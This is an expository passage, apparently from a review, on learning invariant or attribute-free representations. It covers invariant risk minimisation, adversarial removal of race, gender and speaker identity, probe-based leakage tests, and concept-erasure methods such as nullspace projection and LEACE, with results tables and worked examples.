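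More pressure to make features the same across domains is not always better. In one dataset with several tissues, moderate pressure made the errors in predicted age more even across tissues, but very strong pressure made them less even again. The team thinks the very strong pressure had started to remove useful biological information.

### Asking for the same predictor instead

Some researchers have given up on making the features match. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) asks for features from which the same classifier is the best possible one in every domain. If Φ is the encoder, w is the classifier on top of it and R_e is the average loss in domain e, the method minimises

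Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best classifier for Φ in every training domain

Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a disease at every hospital, but 20% of patients smoke at hospital A and 80% smoke at hospital B. Invariant risk minimisation can keep smoking status as a feature because it predicts the disease in the same way at both hospitals. Alignment cannot keep it because the share of smokers differs, so an encoder that sees only smoking status could match the two hospitals only by discarding that information.

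Matching features separately among the ill and among the healthy would not repair alignment here. Among ill patients, 43% are smokers at hospital A and 92% at hospital B, so the encoder would still have to drop smoking. *Invariant Risk Minimization* includes a similar failure. Its domains differ only in the distribution of inputs, and the raw input supports the same prediction rule in all of them. Yet this kind of matching almost surely rejects every useful representation that supports the same rule across domains.

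Invariant risk minimisation is therefore not guaranteed to remove the domain. In the smoking example, guessing "hospital B" for smokers and "hospital A" for non-smokers is right 80% of the time if the hospitals are equally large. A network can satisfy the condition perfectly even when a probe can predict the hospital from its features.

The condition also allows any shortcut that is equally reliable in all the training domains. Suppose that every training hospital has the same share of ill patients and uses its portable scanner for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The best way to predict illness from the type of scanner is then the same at every hospital, so the shortcut satisfies the condition.

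The main objection is that deep networks are nonlinear, while the method's theoretical guarantees, as Deng and colleagues note, rely on linearity. A nonlinear encoder can output a reliable feature for inputs that resemble the training data and a shortcut for all other inputs. The same classifier is then the best one in every training domain, so the condition holds exactly. At a new hospital whose scans do not resemble the training data, the network would rely entirely on the shortcut.

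## Removing an attribute by training against an adversary

Domain alignment hides where an input came from. The same kind of training can hide an attribute of each input, such as the gender of a tweet's author. The aim is a representation that still supports one task, such as judging the tweet's sentiment, but doesn't let any classifier predict the attribute better than always guessing the same value would.

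Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, work out what this training would achieve under ideal conditions. Let h be the representation of an input, y its task label and s the attribute to hide. As in domain alignment, training pushes the encoder to help the task classifier and defeat the adversary, and γ sets the strength of the adversarial pressure. Suppose the networks have unlimited capacity, and the adversary and the task classifier are always the best possible ones for the current encoder. Both then output the true probabilities, and the encoder only has to minimise

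H(y|h) − γ H(s|h)

The best encoder leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the label and as much as possible about the attribute. It can fully achieve both if the attribute has nothing to do with the label. Otherwise the two goals conflict, as they did for the hospitals with different rates of illness.

In practice, training doesn't remove the attribute completely. Xie and colleagues trained a network to recognise 38 people's faces while hiding which of five directions the light came from. It recognised 89% of the faces, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. A classifier could identify the lighting with 96% accuracy from the original pictures and 57% from the network's representation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the representation still contained much of the information about lighting.

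### A fresh probe on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much a real adversary misses. They used two collections of tweets:

- The first had labels for the author's race, with 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. An algorithm had estimated race partly from the words in the tweets, so the language was unusually revealing.
- The second had 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from 436 people. Annotators had looked up each person's gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over).

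One task was to predict whether an emoji deleted from a tweet was positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, whose name was also deleted. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time for every task and attribute.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and its final state served as the representation. In the run that hid race from a sentiment classifier, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but a fresh probe with the same design as the adversary, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%.

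| Task | Attribute | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of it for gender.

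The encoder failed to hide the attributes even in the tweets it was trained on, not only in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, and the probes were still right 58% to 64% of the time.

The pair also combined parts of a leaky encoder and a guarded one to locate the leak. With the leaky encoder's LSTM and the guarded encoder's word vectors, a probe identified race with 67.8% accuracy. With the guarded encoder's LSTM and the leaky encoder's word vectors, accuracy was 59.3%. Most of the leak therefore came from how the LSTM combined the words. The word vectors still contributed, perhaps because rare words appeared too seldom for training to remove racial information from their vectors. Tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly did contain rarer words.

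### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, changing the weight of its loss, or training up to five adversaries at once from different random starting points. The table shows a fresh probe's accuracy for the best setting of each kind. The main task was predicting sentiment when the attribute was race, and predicting mentions when it was gender or age.

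| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other weight | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting reduced the probe's accuracy to 50% without ruining the main task, and none was best for all three attributes. These figures also make the method look slightly better than it is, because they are the best of several runs on the same test tweets. Combining the changes did not help. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task.

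The leak was worse when the attribute was correlated with the task. After the pair made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, a fresh probe scored 73.5% with ordinary training and 60.6% with the standard adversary. Larger adversaries raised the score to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and five adversaries together lowered it only to 58.6%.

### Whether the leak carries over to new text

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiments on gender and age, then applied the same probes to text from other sources.

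| Text | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, same collection | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another Twitter collection | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

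On data from outside the original collection, the probes did little better than chance, apart from one odd score for age in blogs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned quirks of one sample, such as a topic its younger users happened to discuss. They also showed people some of the tweets for which the probes had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and the people could not tell whether men or women had written them.

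The probes' poor transfer weakens the claim that the encoders had learned general signs of gender or age. It is not evidence that adversarial training worked, because probes on the ordinary encoders transferred just as badly. A probe trained on tweets may also fail on blogs even if a probe trained on blogs would succeed. The team did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg's probe had identified with 59.7% accuracy in 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

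The original warning about the adversary's score still holds, because the adversary and the fresh probe used the same tweets. Any quirk that helped the probe was also available to the adversary, which failed to detect it. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove an attribute.

Ravichander and colleagues found a much larger gap in a setting where quirks of a sample cannot explain it. In their task of deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter, they trained an adversary to detect the irrelevant letter c. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.4%, but a fresh probe detected the c in new strings with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 90.3% without adversarial training. The c was easier to detect at all six strengths of adversarial training they tried than with none.

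### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The adversary's average log loss is the sum of two parts:

adversary's loss = H(s|h) + (how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones)

The distance in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. Training rewards the encoder for raising the total. The encoder can do this by removing information about the attribute, which raises the uncertainty H(s|h), or by merely confusing the adversary, which raises the divergence. The ideal analysis assumes that the adversary is always optimal, so it leaves out confusion.

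In practice, the adversary lags behind the encoder. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary has learned to predict "man" when the number is positive. The encoder can make every prediction wrong by swapping the signs. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps the signs back. The adversary's accuracy may average 50% over many swaps, even though a new probe trained on the finished encoder's output would classify everyone correctly.

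Elazar and Goldberg's probe predicted the attribute better than an adversary of the same design, possibly because the adversary lagged behind the encoder during training. But lag may not be the whole explanation, because they also tried resetting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start, and neither improved on their other methods.

The adversary may also have too little capacity. A linear adversary cannot detect the sign hidden in two numbers from the earlier example, so its weights shrink to zero. It then passes no gradient back and does not change the encoder. Xie and colleagues tried to remove information about whether a sentence was in French or German from a translation network's representations. Simple feedforward adversaries did not work, so they had to use an LSTM.

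The gradients can also be weakest on the examples that reveal the attribute most clearly. If the adversary gives probability p to the correct attribute, the reversed gradient of its log loss is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a tweet where the adversary gives the author's actual gender a probability of 99%, and 0.99 for a tweet where it gives 1%. Tzeng and colleagues' version, which aims for equal probabilities, avoids this problem because its factor is 0.49 in both cases and its gradient pushes the adversary's answer towards 50%.

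### When the objective favours keeping the attribute

Better optimisation would not solve everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that even the combined objective can prefer an encoder that keeps the attribute. They return to the example of gender and profession, with gender as the attribute to hide. The premises are:

1. A frozen encoder stores profession and gender in separate features.
2. Each kind of feature is enough, by itself, for a linear classifier to predict its own label perfectly.
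3. A trainable linear layer combines these features, and linear classifiers for profession and gender both read its output.
4. Training favours a large margin between the classifier's boundary and the nearest examples.
5. For the people nearest the boundary of a classifier that uses only the profession features, gender also points to the correct profession.

In an invented example, the two professions are coded as +1 and −1, and the layer outputs one number. A clean layer outputs the profession feature, while a tilted one outputs 0.8 × profession feature + 0.6 × gender feature. Both sets of weights have length 1, so the tilted layer gets no advantage from having larger weights overall.

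| Profession | Gender feature | Profession feature | Clean output | Tilted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | −1.8 |

The sign of either output gives the correct profession for everyone. An adversary that predicts gender from the sign is correct for two of the four people with either output. Moving its threshold cannot give it an advantage on the tilted output, because both outputs rank the four people in the same order. But the tilted output has a margin of 1.4 instead of 1, so training the profession classifier favors it.

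The tilted layer makes the classifier's predicted profession depend on gender. For a new person with a profession feature of 0.5, the tilted output is 1.0 if the gender feature is +1 and −0.2 if it is −1.

The argument so far shows only that the adversary is equally accurate on both layers. The full objective also rewards a high adversary loss, which could still favour the clean layer. To rule that out, Kumar and colleagues also assume that, near the boundaries, gender helps the profession classifier more than it helps the adversary. Under this assumption, the tilted layer has the lower combined loss.

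Removing an attribute can also hurt performance on the main task. Suppose gender can be guessed correctly from profession for 80% of people. An adversary can then guess gender with 80% accuracy from a layer that keeps only profession, so forcing its accuracy down to 50% destroys information about profession. Stopping at 80% would preserve the profession feature, but it would not prove that the gender feature was gone.

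The theorem assumes frozen features and linear layers, and it proves that a bad solution exists, not that training finds it. It also assumes that the attribute and the label are correlated, so it does not easily explain the leaks in balanced data. The experiments drop these simplifications. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and measured how much its accuracy fell on examples that broke the usual correlation, compared with a classifier that did not use the attribute.

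In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another without relying on negation words such as "nobody". Adversarial training reduced its reliance on these words but did not eliminate it. It did not significantly reduce reliance on gender or race in tweets. When applied to a classifier that barely used the attribute it was meant to remove, adversarial training made the classifier use that attribute more.

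### Censored representations, by dataset and by layer

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) studied the same problem with a focus on privacy. They use *overlearning* for a network's tendency to learn attributes that are not part of its task, and *censoring* for attempts to remove them. Their attacker sees only the representation of an input and trains a probe on the attacker's own labelled examples.

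They also tried to undo the censoring. The attacker trains a separate network to predict the attribute, then learns to convert each censored representation into the features that network produces for the same input. A probe then predicts the attribute from the converted features.

| Dataset and task | Attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial censoring | After undoing it | Task accuracy before and after censoring |
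|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: risk of death | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 84.3%, 80.2% |
| UTKFace: gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| FaceScrub: gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 98.8%, 97.9% |
| Places365: indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 91.4%, 90.8% |
| Twitter: author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
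| Yelp: review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% | 57.8%, 56.8% |
| PIPA: identity | Same photo or not | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | – | 77.3%, 52.0% |

PIPA was the only dataset on which censoring reduced the attacker's accuracy to near chance, and there the network also lost a third of its accuracy at recognising people. On FaceScrub, the attacker was more accurate after undoing the censoring than it was with the uncensored representation. Undoing the censoring must have made the existing information easier to use.

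Increasing the adversarial pressure hurt performance on the main task for FaceScrub and Twitter while barely hindering the attacker. On UTKFace and Yelp, it made the attacker more accurate.

A different form of censoring, which penalises an estimate of the mutual information, sometimes did better. On Places365, it reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.3%, close to guessing, while task accuracy fell only to 89.8%. So Song and Shmatikov's claim that censoring cannot prevent overlearning without destroying a network's accuracy seems too strong for that dataset. But the method failed on PIPA, where the attacker still scored 82.0% and task accuracy fell to 29.6%.

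Censoring also needs training examples in which the attribute varies. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed them with faces of four races. The probes identified race with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on all the races. An adversary could not have prevented this, because it cannot learn to predict race from training faces that are all of the same race.

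These tests censored and probed the last hidden layer, but an attacker with a copy of the network can use any layer. The pair therefore censored each layer of a FaceScrub gender classifier in turn. They then reused each layer of the censored network as the start of a new network for identifying people, which they fine-tuned on a small dataset. The table shows the change in the gender classifier's accuracy and the largest advantage any reused layer gave over training from scratch, both in percentage points.

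| Censored layer | Gender accuracy, moderate pressure | Best reuse, moderate | Gender accuracy, strong pressure | Best reuse, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −45.3 | −2.8 |
| 2 (convolutional) | −2.9 | +1.0 | −20.3 | −3.3 |
| 3 (convolutional) | −0.6 | +1.5 | −45.2 | −2.1 |
| 4 (fully connected) | −0.2 | +6.7 | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| 5 (fully connected) | +0.1 | +7.4 | −0.9 | +5.6 |

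Censoring the top layers lowers gender accuracy only slightly but leaves useful features in the layers below. Censoring the third layer at moderate pressure is the best compromise in the table, since it left a reuse advantage of 1.5 points and lowered gender accuracy by only 0.6 points. However, the reuse advantage measures how useful the features are for training a new network, and a probe might still recover identity from them.

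### Known speakers and new ones

Speech recognition raises a similar privacy problem. A phone could encode speech on the device and send only the representation to a company's servers for transcription, but the representation may reveal who is speaking. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder against an adversary that had to identify which of 251 speakers was talking.

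They then ran two tests. In the first, they trained the adversary further with the encoder frozen, then tested whether it could identify the same 251 people from new recordings. In the second, a separate system judged whether recordings of 29 other people came from a claimed speaker. The second test is scored by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. A lower rate means less privacy.

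| Representation | Known speakers identified | Error rate for new speakers | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features before encoding | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Ordinary training | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Weaker adversarial pressure | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Stronger adversarial pressure | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training almost stopped the adversary from identifying the known speakers, but it left new speakers easier to verify than ordinary training for transcription did.

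Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary had too little capacity or too few training speakers, or that training against speaker identification does not protect against speaker verification. An encoder could make 251 particular voices hard to tell apart without removing the general features that distinguish voices. But the comparison changes the attack as well as the speakers. The verification system was trained from scratch on far more speech, so it might also have recognised the known speakers better than the adversary did.

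The choice of layer also matters. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that speech-recognition encoders represent a speaker's identity mainly in their intermediate layers, and explores a removal method that targets those features.

### One vector in a language model

More recent work found similar limits in a much larger network. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, to summarise patients' hospital stays. A hospital's software might store a vector from such a model for later searches, even where it restricts access to the notes. The team tried to remove information about the patient's recorded race, which had five equally common categories, from the activations at the prompt's last token.

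The adversary was linear, and training changed only small added weight matrices. Without adversarial pressure, fresh linear probes identified race from the last-token vector with 23.0% accuracy and nonlinear probes with 21.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. With adversarial pressure, they scored 20.3% and 20.6%. Both scores are close to chance, but there was little signal to remove.

The result also did not last. The team had used separate data to choose the saved version from step 1,200. By step 2,000 of the same run, the linear probe was back at 22.7% and the nonlinear one at 22.8%. With 25 times the adversarial pressure, the linear probe still scored 22.8% at step 2,000, while the summaries' overlap with the doctors' text fell to about half that of ordinary fine-tuning.

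Race was much easier to read from the average of the activations at all the prompt's tokens, another vector that software might store. In the second-to-last layer, a linear probe on this average scored 32.2% both before and after adversarial training aimed at the last token. Even when Liu and colleagues aimed a nonlinear adversary at the average itself, race could still be predicted with 30.8% accuracy from the least revealing version. They suggest that the average combines small clues from many words.

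The summaries also revealed race. A classifier identified race from them with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for the original model's summaries and 29.8% for the doctors' summaries. The model can draw on every token of the prompt as it writes, so hiding race at the last token does not keep it out of the summaries.

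## Erasure with a guarantee, its scope and its cost

When one adversary fails to predict an attribute from a representation, a better one may still succeed. *Concept erasure* avoids training against an adversary by leaving the encoder unchanged and transforming the representations it produces. If researchers choose a class of probes in advance, they can sometimes calculate a transformation that provably prevents every probe in that class from recovering the attribute. This works best for linear probes.

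### Projecting out what linear classifiers find

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations. Its weights form a matrix A.
2. Project every representation onto the null space of A, so that the classifier gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected representations, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common value.

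Each round removes one dimension if the attribute has two values. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry part of the signal.

The team tried this on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using words that lean towards "he" or "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

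A network with one hidden layer still identified the gender of 85.0% of the words, but another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, did no better than chance.

The method can also remove useful information. When the team applied it with 300 classifiers to short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

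### Equal means and the smallest edit

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe has a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. The first half of the proof assumes that the probe outputs b + AX for a representation X and that the loss is convex, as log loss is.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if it gave its average output to every member of that class.
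2. Because the probe is linear, its average output for a class is its output at the class mean.
3. If all the classes have the same mean, this output is the same for every class, so a constant guess could do at least as well.

Conversely, if the means differ, giving a constant probe a small weight along the direction of that difference can lower its log loss.

Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and each number in the representation. An eraser therefore only has to remove the directions that covary with the attribute, and a two-valued attribute has just one. Many linear maps do this. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

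r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

LEACE needs no repeated training and removes far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. To erase parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the BERT biographies, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

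### Four points that a linear probe cannot separate

This example is adapted from one in the LEACE paper. The attribute s is +1 or −1, and there are four equally common representations.

| s | Before erasure | After LEACE | First number squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 9 |
| +1 | (−3, −2) | (−3, −3) | 9 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Before erasure, the second number minus the first equals s, so a linear probe can recover s perfectly. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second number covaries with s.

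Setting the second number to zero would make the class means equal, with an average squared change of 6. LEACE instead replaces the second number with the best estimate of it from the first, which here is a copy of the first number. Each point then moves by only 1, and both class means become (0, 0).

No linear probe can now achieve a lower log loss than always predicting 50%. But a probe that squares the first number gets 9 for one class and 1 for the other, so it predicts s perfectly.

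The guarantee also applies to loss rather than accuracy. The rule "+1 if the first number is above 2" classifies three of the four points correctly, but training a linear probe on log loss would not find it.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Defeating every possible probe requires the erased representation Z to be independent of the attribute, so that I(Z;S) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit on how much Z can then retain of the original representation X:

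I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|S)

The eraser's only input is X, so S adds nothing about Z once X is known. Therefore, I(Z;X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S). The first term is zero under perfect erasure, and the second is at most H(X|S), the uncertainty about X that remains when S is known.

The four points above contain two bits of information, and one bit remains uncertain once s is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. Keeping only the sign of the first number reaches that limit. The sign is independent of s because each class has one positive and one negative case.

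The paper proposes that an eraser can reach the limit only when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that they contain the same list of probabilities, possibly attached to different representations. This is true of erasers that use no randomness. A random eraser can do better. Suppose that one group is split 50–50 between two representations and the other 90–10. The eraser can use three outputs, with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% in both groups:

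- In the first group, one representation always gives the first output, and the other gives the second or third.
- In the second group, the common representation gives the first or second output, and the rare one always gives the third.

The output contains no information about the group, but anyone who knows the group can recover the original representation from it, so this eraser also reaches the limit.

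A more serious problem is that information about X may be hard to use. Another perfect eraser for the four points outputs "a" for (3, 4) and (−1, −2), and "b" for the other two. It also keeps one bit, but its output contains no information about the sign of the first number. The erased representation would be useless for a later task that depended on that sign.

In tests on synthetic data, linear erasers kept most of the information but leaked the attribute, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid the attribute but lost much of the other information. The paper's eraser hid the attribute fully and reached the limit when the distributions were permutations. But it requires the exact distributions, which had to be estimated from samples for real word and text embeddings, so the proof doesn't guarantee the result there.

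### Matching whole distributions

LEACE makes the class means equal. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use a projection to try to make the whole class distributions equal. Their loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the class means after a kernel has mapped the representations into a much larger space. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.

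The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. Keeping fewer makes the classes easier to match but preserves less information. For the four points above, no projection onto a line works. Making the class means equal would require dropping the second number, but the first number still distinguishes the classes because it is ±3 in one and ±1 in the other. The method would therefore have to discard both numbers, whereas a nonlinear eraser could keep the sign of the first.

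Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a nonlinear encoder instead. They explain that some earlier kernel methods leaked the attribute because they mapped representations into a richer space and erased it linearly there. This prevents linear probes in that space from recovering the attribute, but not probes that combine the space's features nonlinearly.

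Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, works in rounds. Each round trains an encoder to reduce a kernel measure of dependence on the attribute being erased while preserving dependence on the original representation and, if labels are available, on the task. A second step makes the remaining useful features more prominent without exposing the attribute. Because erasure is gradual, they can plot task accuracy against how readable the attribute remains. They found that erasure reduced task accuracy less in more capable language models, whose representations are better *disentangled*, meaning they keep different properties more separate.

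*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares its own method with Obliviator on the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges cover versions of Obliviator trained with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, new method |
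|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Obliviator's best result is higher for DeepSeek than for BERT at a similar level of erasure, which fits the claim about disentanglement, but the new method's results do not fit it. Profession accuracy without erasure was 80.5% for BERT and 84.8% for DeepSeek, so erasure lowered it by about 6.5 points for BERT and 8.5 for DeepSeek. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the eraser as well as on the representation.

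The new method trains an encoder to produce Z from X, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute S. A penalty pushes Z towards independence from S. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, Z keeps H(X|S) of the information in X, the most that any perfect eraser can keep. They assume that everything worth keeping in X is independent of S.

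Real training only approximates these conditions. In one test, the team erased race from representations of tweets and checked for remaining dependence on race. They detected none in any of the 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but detected it in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. On the same dataset, a four-layer network identified race with 52.9% accuracy and a simple nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

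### Undoing the transformation

Anyone who knows an invertible map can reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters for maps that steer a language model away from toxic text by changing its activations. They applied each map to activations from Qwen2.5-7B and trained new probes on the results to predict whether the prompt was toxic. They then reversed the map where possible and trained probes again.

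Probes were 86.8% accurate on the original activations. MiMiC, a map that matches the mean and covariance of toxic and non-toxic activations, reduced this to 71.3%, about what someone could achieve from the prompt's topic alone. Undoing the map raised accuracy to 84.9%. Two simpler maps, which only shift the activations, hid nothing even before they were undone.

The team's own map passes the activations through a 512-number code and has no inverse. Probes scored 77.1% on its output, where guessing would score 50%, so an irreversible map can still leave much of the signal. The map also made the model's text unusable. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is according to the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807.

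These were steering maps, not erasers like LEACE. LEACE and density matching both use projections, which discard at least one direction, so nobody can reverse them this way. But an attacker can read the nonlinear information LEACE leaves behind without reversing the projection, as the four points show.

### Leakage once the task label is known

Even a representation that is fully independent of an attribute can reveal it when combined with other information. In the earlier example of a sign hidden in two numbers, the product u·s is independent of s, but anyone who knows u can recover s from it.

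He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) study this problem for hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays. The representations should help detect a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. They call it *conditional leakage* when the representation reveals more about the tube than the diagnosis already does.

Suppose half the patients have a tube, and 80% of those with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung. The representation stores the diagnosis and the tube as two numbers, each 0 or 1. LEACE subtracts 0.6 times the tube number from the diagnosis number, adds 0.3 to keep the average diagnosis number the same, and replaces the tube number with a constant.

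| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Share of patients | Diagnosis number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 1.3 |
| No | Yes | 10% | −0.3 |
| No | No | 40% | 0.3 |

The number averages 0.5 both with and without a tube, so no linear probe can predict the tube better than a constant guess. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the number is 0.7 for those with a tube and 1.3 for those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the number to tell perfectly whether a patient has a tube.

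He, Li and colleagues prove that linear erasers cannot avoid this conflict. Suppose that patients with and without a tube have the same mean representation within each diagnosis. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the means for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and let β be the difference in the prevalence of collapsed lung between the two tube groups. The overall means of the tube groups differ by β(μ₁ − μ₀). If the tube is related to the diagnosis, β is not zero, so the overall means can match only if μ₁ = μ₀, in which case a linear probe can no longer recover the diagnosis.

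The usual audits can miss this leakage. In the example, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of ½ + β/2 = 0.8, so an auditor might accept any representation from which an attack scores lower. When LEACE was applied to representations of real chest X-rays, an attack scored below the diagnosis-only reference, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, conditional leakage survived LEACE in all four vision models.

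Their alternative equalises the means within each diagnosis and leaves in place whatever the diagnosis itself reveals. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the task accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE, with about the same conditional leakage.

Conditional leakage may also explain a result from the LEACE paper. Erasing gender from the biographies reduced the typical difference in how often a classifier recognised men and women of the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised the difference back to 0.158. The erased vectors probably still revealed gender within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 2020 and, in some experiments, trained each gender classifier on people from a single profession.

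### Removing detail but keeping the scene

Sometimes the sensitive signal is not one labelled attribute but all the fine detail that would allow someone to reconstruct a picture. Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, place a small network after a frozen CLIP encoder. During training, an image generator tries to rebuild each picture from the small network's output. The small network and the task's classifier are trained together to minimise

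L = L_task − λ L_rec

where L_task is the classification loss, L_rec measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

The removal was selective. Reconstructions became 2.5 times worse on DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look, while scene-recognition accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected version. This is possible because recognising a scene requires much less detail than rebuilding a picture, which also depends on textures, skin tones and the shapes of faces.

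The generator stays frozen while the small network trains, so it is easy to defeat. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore trained a new generator on the protected features before evaluating them, much as other researchers train a fresh probe. They also point out that, by the data processing inequality, no attacker can recover more information than the features contain, but this doesn't limit how much they contain. The small network outputs as many numbers as it receives and starts by passing them through unchanged, and nothing in the loss prevents it from remaining invertible. The results therefore show that this kind of generator has difficulty rebuilding the pictures, but they don't show that the information is absent.

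### One layer and one data distribution

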